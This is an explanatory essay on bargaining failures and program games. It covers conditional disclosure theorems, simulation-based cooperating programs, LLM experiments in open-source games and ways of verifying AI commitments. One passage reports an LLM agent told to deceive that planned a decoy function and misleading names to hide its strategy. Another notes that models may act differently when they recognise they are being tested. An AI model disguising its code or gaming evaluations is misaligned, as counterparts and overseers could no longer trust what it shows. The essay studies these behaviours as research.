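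Fearon's example is the war between Japan and Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were confident of victory and refused to compromise, while Japan's chief of staff put the chance of a Japanese victory at 50% if Japan attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about both armies. But the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it told them how good its forces were, and Japan could have ruined its plan by explaining how it intended to win.

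### A strong or a weak opponent

Suppose A makes B a single offer from the 100 units. B accepts any offer at least as good as war and otherwise fights. The winner of a war takes everything, and each side loses 20 units by fighting. A strong B wins 60% of the time, so war is worth 40 to B and 20 to A. A weak B wins 30% of the time, so war is worth 10 to B and 50 to A. A thinks there is a 30% chance that B is strong.

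| A's offer | Payoff to A if B is strong | Payoff to A if B is weak | A's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 (war) | 90 | 69 |
| 40 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 40 if B is strong, 10 if B is weak | 60 | 90 | 81 |

If A doesn't know B's strength, its best offer is 10, which leads to war 30% of the time. A would take this risk whenever the chance of a strong B was below 3/7, or about 43%. If A could verify B's strength, it would make the offer in the bottom row, and they would never fight.

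A makes the same offer whether war or peace follows. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues from this that his conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that explaining a particular war is like explaining why a coin landed heads.

Visible code doesn't help A if B's strength stays hidden. A could publish a program that offers 40 to any B that claims to be strong, but a weak B would gain 30 by lying. A could make the claim risky by paying 40 with probability x and otherwise fighting. A weak B would then average 10 + 30x by lying, so A would have to pay it at least that much for telling the truth. A's average would be

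0.7(90 − 30x) + 0.3(20 + 40x) = 69 − 9x.

This is highest when x is 0, which means A offers 10 and fights every strong B. To rule out war, A would have to set x to 1 and give every B 40.

### Why B may refuse to prove its strength

Now suppose B can let A's inspectors measure its strength. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) explains that a strong B will agree to the inspection if it reveals nothing else. If B refuses, A can therefore infer that B is weak. Economists call this unravelling.

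But a strong B has little to gain from disclosure. After the inspection, A offers it 40, the same as it would have got from war, so A gets the whole benefit of avoiding war. Even a small loss from disclosure would therefore deter B.

The ability to disclose can even hurt the party that has it, as *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) finds for some equilibria in a general class of such games. Suppose B has a 50% chance of being strong. Without inspections, A would offer 40 and keep 60, because offering 10 would leave it with only 55 on average. If strong Bs prove their strength through inspections, A offers only 10 to a B that doesn't. B's average falls from 40 to 25, and the inspections prevent no wars, because both types would have accepted 40 without them.

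The obstacle is larger when proving one fact also reveals another. In the main example of *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023), B also has a weak point in one of two places, and inspectors who measure B's strength will learn which. A wouldn't launch a sneak attack on a guess, because it would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one, but it will attack once it knows where the weak point is.

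Suppose B would lose 15 from the attack. A strong B that agreed to the inspection would get 40 − 15 = 25, so it refuses and gets 40 by fighting. A can then no longer infer from a refusal that B is weak, so A offers 10 as before, and war still follows 30% of the time.

DiGiovanni and Clifton expect AI systems to face similar problems. An AI might have to show its source code or all the weights of its neural network to prove a single fact. If the network has no cleanly separated parts, this could also show others how to exploit it. An AI that could prove its strength without revealing anything else wouldn't have this problem.

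### Disclosing only to a program that has committed

B's program can instead disclose its type only if A's program has made certain commitments. For example, it might agree to an inspection only if A's program will offer a strong B 45 and won't attack the weak point. If B is strong, it then gets 45 instead of 40, and A gets 55 instead of 20. A weak B can't claim the 45, because A's program gives that much only after B proves it is strong.

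DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for programs of this kind, which they first describe as abstract devices. Each device has one rule for choosing an action and another for deciding whom to tell about its owner's type. Both rules can depend on the other players' devices. As in Tennenholtz's folk theorem, a set of average payoffs is achievable in equilibrium if and only if it is feasible and individually rational, but both conditions now take types into account:

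- The joint plan that produces the payoffs can depend on everyone's type and on a shared random signal.
- Each type of each player must get at least what it could secure against a punishment by the others.

With two players, the second condition requires a punishment strategy sⱼ for player j such that, for every type tᵢ of player i,

vᵢ(tᵢ) ≥ max over aᵢ of E[uᵢ(t, aᵢ, sⱼ(tⱼ))].

Here vᵢ(tᵢ) is the average payoff of type tᵢ, t is the pair of types, and E is the average over player j's possible types, given what player i knows. The punishment can depend on player j's type but not on player i's, so player j can punish player i even if player i has disclosed nothing. Player j must keep its own type hidden while doing so.

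An earlier theorem by Forges, for players that can make conditional commitments but can't prove their types, had a third condition that no type could gain by imitating another. This rules out giving a strong B 45 and a weak B 10. Verified disclosure removes the condition, so every efficient outcome that satisfies the second condition is an equilibrium, including ones without war.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the players will reach such an outcome. A's original offer of 10 gives 69 to A, 40 to a strong B and 10 to a weak B. These payoffs also meet both conditions, so the offer remains an equilibrium, with war 30% of the time.

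### Avoiding endless simulation

The devices in the proof recognise each other by identity, so, like COPY, they don't cooperate with a different device that would behave in the same way. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore design a program that responds to what the other program does, extending the simulation method behind GROUNDED. In simplified form, for two players:

```
def DISCLOSES(other):
    if shared_random() < 0.05:
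        return True
    return other.discloses() and other.acts() == AGREED

def ACTS(other):
    if not other.discloses():
        return PUNISH
    if shared_random() < 0.05 or other.acts() == AGREED:
        return AGREED
    return PUNISH
```

Calls to other.discloses() and other.acts() simulate the other program playing against this one. ACTS checks for disclosure first because it needs the other side's type to carry out the agreed plan, such as offering 45 to a strong B and 10 to a weak one.

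Shared random numbers end the simulations, as in Cooper and colleagues' programs. At each level, both programs receive the same number. When the numbers at two successive levels are below 0.05, the programs at that depth disclose and cooperate without simulating further. At each earlier level, the simulation then returns cooperation, so the programs there cooperate too. The programs have no access to their depth, so they can't distinguish a simulation from the real game.

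A cheat can still gain a little, because the program sometimes cooperates or discloses without checking. If ε is the probability of doing so and ū is the highest payoff in the game, DiGiovanni and Clifton show that switching to another program gains at most

δ = ū((1 − ε)⁻² − 1).

With a highest payoff of 100, this is about 10.8 units when ε is 5% and 2 units when ε is 1%. But a smaller ε makes the simulations longer. On average, it takes 420 levels to get two successive numbers below 5%, and 10,100 levels to get two below 1%. The number of calls can also grow exponentially with depth. The proof shows that the programs finish, but it doesn't show that they finish in a practical amount of time.

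If a program's code contains the private facts, the other side could read them before agreeing to anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the facts in a separate module, or having both AIs put copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies read each other's full code and report only the resulting actions and permitted disclosures. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents.

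*NDAI Agreements* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement for an inventor who must describe an invention to sell it but fears that the buyer will then use it without paying. Both sides send AI agents into a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that keeps its data secret. As *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) summarises the scheme, the environment releases the invention and the payment commitment together if the agents agree, and otherwise deletes all record of the negotiation. The scheme protects the inventor only as long as the environment is secure.

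### Wars that conditional disclosure does not prevent

The theorem applies only to facts that a player can prove. Inspectors might count an owner's data centres, but would find it harder to measure how much loss the owner would accept before giving in. Fearon argues that uncertainty about willingness to fight can cause a war even between states that agree about who would win. In the strong-or-weak example, B's payoff from war could be 40 because it fights well or because it hardly minds the damage. If B hardly minds the damage but can't prove it, A will still offer 10.

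Parties with the same facts may also forecast different outcomes. Fearon notes that analysts with the same information could disagree about a war because it is too complex to predict reliably. He sets this case aside because he is explaining war between fully rational parties. DiGiovanni and Clifton's model also excludes it by assuming that the players start from the same probabilities. But two AIs from different developers could inspect everything and still each expect to win.

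The players must also be unable to go back on their commitments. B can't make A forget B's weak point, so A's promise not to attack has to hold after the inspection. If A's owner can replace the program then, a strong B that expected 45 could end up with 30.

Fearon shows that an inability to make binding promises can cause war even when nobody has private information. Suppose two sides are dividing 100 units, whoever attacks first wins them all 75% of the time, and fighting costs each side 20. Attacking first is then worth 55, so each side needs at least 55 to leave the other alone. Together they need 110, which is more than there is to divide. A declining power may likewise attack a rising rival now because it fears the terms the rival will impose later. Code that fixed the rival's future demands could remove that motive, but only if the rival could not rewrite it after growing stronger.

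DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the transparency and commitment abilities their result requires. They also doubted that independently trained neural networks would understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinated.

Even with those abilities, the players have to choose the same equilibrium. In the 2022 version of the example, the agreed plan gives B a share equal to its chance of winning a war, 60 if it is strong and 30 if it is weak. A then averages 61, less than the 69 it gets by offering 10 and risking war. A would prefer a plan that pays B only 40 if it is strong and 10 if it is weak, which would give A an average of 81. If A's program will pay a strong B 45, but B's program discloses only to a program that will pay a strong B 60, then B discloses nothing, A offers 10, and a strong B fights. The players have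 miscoordinated again, although both were willing to exchange proof for a peaceful deal.

The theorem also assumes that the players submit their devices simultaneously. If A has already bound itself to offer 10 whatever B proves, a strong B gains nothing by disclosing its strength and will fight. But A would do better to publish a program that offers 10 to most opponents and 41 to a B that proves its strength and promises not to attack A's weak point. A would then average 80.7 instead of 69, a strong B would get 41 instead of 40, and the two would avoid war even though A had committed first.

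## Language models that write and read each other's programs

In the earlier cases, researchers wrote the programs by hand and kept them short enough to prove things about. Language models can write longer programs and read code that nobody simplified for them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested both abilities in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (December 2025).

### Predicting what a program will do

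Their reading test, SPARC, uses 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, averaging 76 lines each, from a public Python library. A model reads one program's code and predicts whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran each program to find the right answer. Because a model might recognise a famous strategy by its name, they also tested versions without comments or informative class names, and versions in which a tool had replaced almost every name with a random string.

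The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time on the original programs and 84% of the time on the scrambled ones. Some other models did badly when they had to answer immediately. Mistral Small, for example, got 40% of the original programs right this way, but 80% when it reasoned step by step first. Models also made more mistakes about programs that use randomness.

These figures come from an easy version of the problem. An opponent that always cooperates doesn't read the other program's code, so the models never had to work out what happens when two programs analyse each other. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

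Even a modest error rate matters when a mistake leads to conflict. In the 60-or-40 game, suppose an AI misreads 12% of programs, whichever demand they make. Against a program that demands 60, it averages 0.88 × 40 − 0.12 × 50, or about 29. Against a program that demands 40, it averages 0.88 × 60 + 0.12 × 40, or about 58. If it ignored the code and always demanded 40, it would get 40 in both cases, which is better on average than acting on what it reads if more than 62% of programs demand 60.

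### Programs written to cooperate, exploit or deceive

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of one model, Kimi-K2, write programs to play against each other. Each run had ten matches of ten rounds. Before each match, each copy saw its opponent's previous program and the results so far, described a new strategy in words, and turned it into Python. The new program received the opponent's current code as input.

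The programs played two games, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In each round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player earns 1 point for any coin, but if it is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

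The researchers gave the agents one of three instructions. Some agents only had to maximise their score. Others had to maximise it as cooperatively as possible, without deceiving or harming the opponent. The rest could mislead the opponent whenever this helped, for example in how they presented their code.

Agents of all three kinds generally scored best against the cooperative agents, which lost only a few points to the others. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. According to GPT-4o, which the researchers used as a judge, cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against the opponent's last program, while deceptive agents made the most attempts at exploitation. Only the deceptive agents used feints with any frequency.

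The judge classed only about 10% of the programs written after the first match as unrelated to the opponent's previous program. But the programs themselves examined the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards, when they could rely on the opponent's past moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler over time and settled on variants of tit for tat. The first match is the closest to the situation of two AIs negotiating once over a large resource, since they would have no past moves to rely on.

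In one Coin Game run, a deceptive agent tried to hide its strategy in code that its opponent could read. It had worked out that the opponent always moved greedily towards a coin and checked nothing important in the agent's code. It planned to simulate the opponent's reply to each possible move and choose the move with the best net score. To hide this, it planned to include a decoy function that looked like a simple greedy rule, give vague names to the functions that carried out its actual strategy, and add a comment calling the code a "slightly improved greedy heuristic".

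The finished program has the vague names but not the decoy or the comment (the prompt for writing the code forbade comments), and anyone who reads to the end can see the simulation. A disguise like this doesn't change what the code does, so it fools only a reader who fails to trace the whole program. The scrambled programs in SPARC were harder to trace and lowered o4-mini's accuracy by about 3 percentage points, but nobody had designed them to mislead.

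A smaller experiment addressed the main weakness of COPY, which defects against any program whose text differs from its own. Two copies of DeepSeek-V3 each wrote a program that was supposed to cooperate with similar programs, without seeing what the other was writing. Over ten runs of a 20-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves. After a round in which both cooperated, both cooperated again in the next round 305 out of 306 times. It is unclear how much of this cooperation came from comparing code, because the prompt suggested tit for tat as a fallback when the comparison was inconclusive, and two programs playing tit for tat would also keep cooperating.

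### Which instructions survive competition

To see which of the three kinds of agent would spread, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner put their average payoffs into a standard model of evolution. If xᵢ is the share of the population that belongs to type i and A is the table of payoffs between types, the share changes at the rate

xᵢ[(Ax)ᵢ − xᵀAx].

The first term in the brackets is the type's average payoff, and the second is the average for the whole population. A type therefore grows if it earns more than average.

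In the Coin Game, the agents told only to maximise their score took over whatever the starting mixture. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the population could end up with either the cooperative or the deceptive agents. This is less reassuring than the simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, in which hand-picked programs with full access to each other's code always ended in full cooperation. But "deceptive" describes an agent's instructions, so a population of deceptive agents would not necessarily all defect. The payoffs also came from programs written by a single model, and another model might write different ones.

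### Sharing an endowment after reading the other side's strategy

The experiment closest to dividing a resource uses strategies written in ordinary English instead of code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a game in which one player, the dictator, has an endowment of 60 and can either split it equally or keep it all. The recipient has no say, but the dictator's strategy can depend on the text of the recipient's strategy, and the two players in each pair each play both roles.

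Claude Opus 4.6 read both texts and decided what the dictator's strategy implied. Each of nine strategies played dictator against all nine, including a copy of itself, which gave 81 decisions. The dictator shared in 55 of them (68%).

| Strategy | When it shares | Times it shared | Times others shared with it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | If the recipient would share with it | 8 | 8 | 59.1 |
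| Cooperation coalition | If the recipient is cooperative but not overly generous | 3 | 7 | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | If the recipient would share with someone who always shares | 5 | 7 | 57.7 |
| Conditional cooperator | If the recipient reciprocates | 7 | 7 | 56.3 |
| Anti-exploiter | If the recipient seems cooperative or kind | 8 | 7 | 55.6 |
| Universalizability | If copies of the recipient would share with each other | 8 | 7 | 55.6 |
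| Intelligence | If the recipient's own decisions depend on whom it faces | 7 | 6 | 52.9 |
| Generous | Always | 9 | 5 | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Never | 0 | 1 | 40.4 |

(The last two columns of counts include each strategy's decision about its own copy.)

Glass didn't run a version of the tournament with hidden strategies, so it doesn't measure how much visibility increased sharing. In theory, a self-interested dictator has a reason to share only when strategies are visible, since otherwise it would gain by taking and risk nothing. Seven of the nine strategies had rules that required reading the opponent's text. Glass also didn't test whether language models would choose such strategies for themselves, because the models only interpreted texts they were given.

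The scores also depend on diminishing returns. A player who receives v units scores ln(1 + v), so a share of 30 is worth 3.43 and the whole 60 is worth 4.11. A dictator who shares therefore loses 0.68, while the recipient gains 3.43. In the 100-unit game, every unit is worth the same. When Glass gave the dictator game equivalent payoffs, so that a share was worth exactly half of the whole endowment, Selfish tied with Mirror, Cooperation coalition and Chivalry.

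Two well-meant strategies also ended up punishing each other. Cooperation coalition takes from Generous because Generous shares with everyone, which rewards takers. Chivalry protects Generous by taking from anyone who takes from it. When the two meet, each takes from the other, and both score 4.11 over the two rounds instead of the 6.87 they would get by sharing. Kokotajlo's two AIs with different ideas of fairness have the same problem, but their fighting destroys something. Here, each player gets 60 units over two rounds whether both share or both take, and taking lowers their scores only because the units are spread unevenly across the rounds.

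Either norm works well once it is common. Glass modelled a population in which better-scoring strategies quickly became more common, and ran the model from 2,000 random starting mixtures of strategies. In about 80% of runs, Mirror, Cooperation coalition and Conditional cooperator took over, each making up a third of the population. In the other 20%, Chivalry and Generous survived alongside Mirror and two others. In both outcomes, nearly everyone shared. But two AIs that had learned their norms in different populations could still clash.

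Mirror has the same circularity that made FairBot hard to analyse. When two copies meet, "share if the other would share with me" is consistent with both sharing and with both taking. Löb's theorem resolves this ambiguity for FairBot. In this tournament, the language model chose to share, on the grounds that strategies of this kind are usually cooperative. Glass calls this a property of the arena rather than the strategy. A different interpreter could have made the other choice, although GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 of the 81 decisions and Claude Fable 5 agreed with it on 78.

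### Writing the best reply to another program

In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use a language model to write each player's program in response to the other's. One player's program stays fixed while o4-mini reads it, writes a program for the other player, tests the two together, and revises the new program using the scores and any error messages. The players then swap roles. The finished programs don't read each other's code, because the model already did so when writing them.

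The researchers tried this in three small games in which both players always receive the same payoff. In one game, the best pair of actions gives each player 11, but a mismatch can give each player −30. The model found the best outcome almost immediately in all three games. It was much less reliable in a grid world where two players had to reach each item of food and collect it together. Some attempts came close to the best known score, but the average rose and fell, and some programs failed to run.

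Players in these games lose out if their choices don't match, but they never disagree about which outcome they want. In the 100-unit game, taking turns would favour whoever wrote the first program. If that program demanded 90, the best reply would be to demand 10. The first player's best reply to 10 would still be 90, so the process would stop there. Bargaining also falls outside the two settings in which Lin and colleagues say it makes sense to show one's code in full. These are fully cooperative settings, where nobody gains from deception, and training in which a system plays a strictly competitive game against itself.

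### No experiment yet with a race to commit

Language models have bargained over resources in other experiments, but without showing each other any code. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 216 people with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a conventional program designed to maximise its gains. Players traded coloured chips in groups of three, and each player valued the chips differently.

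The conventional program earned the most, although others often rejected its offers. The language models made cautious offers that others usually accepted, sometimes giving up to five chips for one. GPT-4o earned about as much as people did, and Gemini 1.5 Pro earned less. An opponent that could commit to a high demand would have reason to target a model that concedes this readily. But these models date from 2024, nobody could make a commitment, and a rejected trade left everyone with the chips they had.

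None of the four studies tested a verification delay or a race to commit, and none had bargainers whose incompatible demands harmed them both:

| Study | Could incompatible demands harm both sides? | Was there a delay in verifying commitments? | Could a player gain by committing first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner | No, the games were social dilemmas | No, although the models themselves saw only the opponent's previous program | No, both submitted programs together |
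| Glass | No, one player decided alone | No | No |
| Lin and colleagues | No, both wanted the same outcome | No | No, payoffs were shared |
| Qian and colleagues | No, a failed trade changed nothing | No, there were no commitments | No |

A direct test would not be hard to set up. Two models could play the 100-unit game over a fixed period. Each could lock in a program at any time, and the other could read it only after a delay. Researchers could vary the delay and see whether the models committed earlier, waited, or wrote programs that could back down.

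The Center on Long-Term Risk plans a more limited kind of test, which looks for models that recommend rash commitments. Its agenda lists several possible failures. A model might endorse a commitment that rules out a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), perhaps because a user asked for that commitment. It might misunderstand what an SPI is, fail to suggest one where it would clearly help, or be too confident about questions that experts still dispute. It might also make a high-stakes decision without looking into SPIs, despite having the time and tools.

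The tests would begin with conversations with a single model and might move on to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to other agents, then to more elaborate simulated worlds. The agenda, published in April 2026, already cited a preliminary example. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), its researchers have since posted a brief report on their first tests of models' willingness to make commitments. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out a workflow for further tests and a rough standard for what counts as unambiguously bad behaviour.

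Examples like these can show that a model sometimes endorses a rash commitment, but not how often it would do so in a real negotiation. According to the agenda, clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts, and results from current models may not apply to future ones. A model's advice to a user might also differ from what it would do when facing another AI that could commit first.

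### From readable programs to neural networks

The programs in these experiments are readable because the researchers asked for Python or English. The models that wrote them are neural networks, whose weights are much harder for another model to read. A network can have billions of weights. Lin and colleagues point out that a network able to take another's weights as input would have to be very large, and the other network would then have to grow to read it.

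Different weights can also produce the same strategy. If someone reorders the units inside a network, the list of weights changes but the network's behaviour doesn't. Two networks that start training from different random numbers can behave alike with completely different weights. A program like COPY would treat such networks as different programs.

The weights are still useful, because anyone who has them can run the model, much as GROUNDED runs the opposing program. But the model may recognise that it is being tested. Glass raises this concern about investigating any real AI system, since the system may be optimising for how it appears in such tests.

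A further problem is that the code on display may not be the code that runs. In all the experiments with programs, the researchers ran the submitted code themselves, so the players could rely on it. The owner of a commercial AI could show one program and run another, or run the right program and then ignore its answer. The available remedies move the trust elsewhere:

- A neutral party can run both programs on its own server. Both owners then have to trust that party.
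- A smart contract can enforce a demand without a trusted operator. Large language models are too big to run inside one, so the contract can hold a model's final demand but not the process that produced it.
- A trusted execution environment can sign a statement identifying the program it has loaded. The owners have to trust the hardware, and the signature says nothing about what the program will do.

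Even if the right code runs, it may reveal very little:

```
def DELEGATE(other):
    return ask_model("What should I demand?", other)
```

Anyone can read this program in full, but its demand depends on a model that may give a different answer each time. Real AI agents are often built this way, with a small amount of ordinary code around a large model. Glass argues that the most practical entrant in a program game today would also work this way, sending the opponent's code to an AI and acting on its summary. Earlier entrants had little success analyzing their opponents' code. In a 2013 tournament open to any program, entrants received each other's source code, but the top three ignored it and played randomly.

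Repeated testing can partly make up for this. Suppose AI 1 runs DELEGATE 20 times and it demands 50 every time. At the usual 95% confidence level, DELEGATE could still demand something else up to 14% of the time. If the other demand is 60, demanding 50 is better for AI 1 than demanding the safer 40 only when the chance of that demand is below 10%. To establish this at the same confidence level, AI 1 would need 29 identical answers, and the tests would have to resemble the real negotiation.

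A more dependable substitute is to put the commitment in the ordinary code and leave the model to work within it:

```
def CAPPED(other):
    demand = ask_model("What should I demand?", other)
    return min(demand, 50)
```

CAPPED never demands more than 50, whatever the model answers. The other side can verify this from the last line without understanding the model, so it can safely demand 50 itself. The scaffolding in the surrogate-goal experiment similarly uses ordinary, readable code to control what the model sees. The same technique can also make an aggressive commitment easy to check. If the last line were "return max(demand, 60)", the program would never demand less than 60, and the other side could verify that just as quickly.
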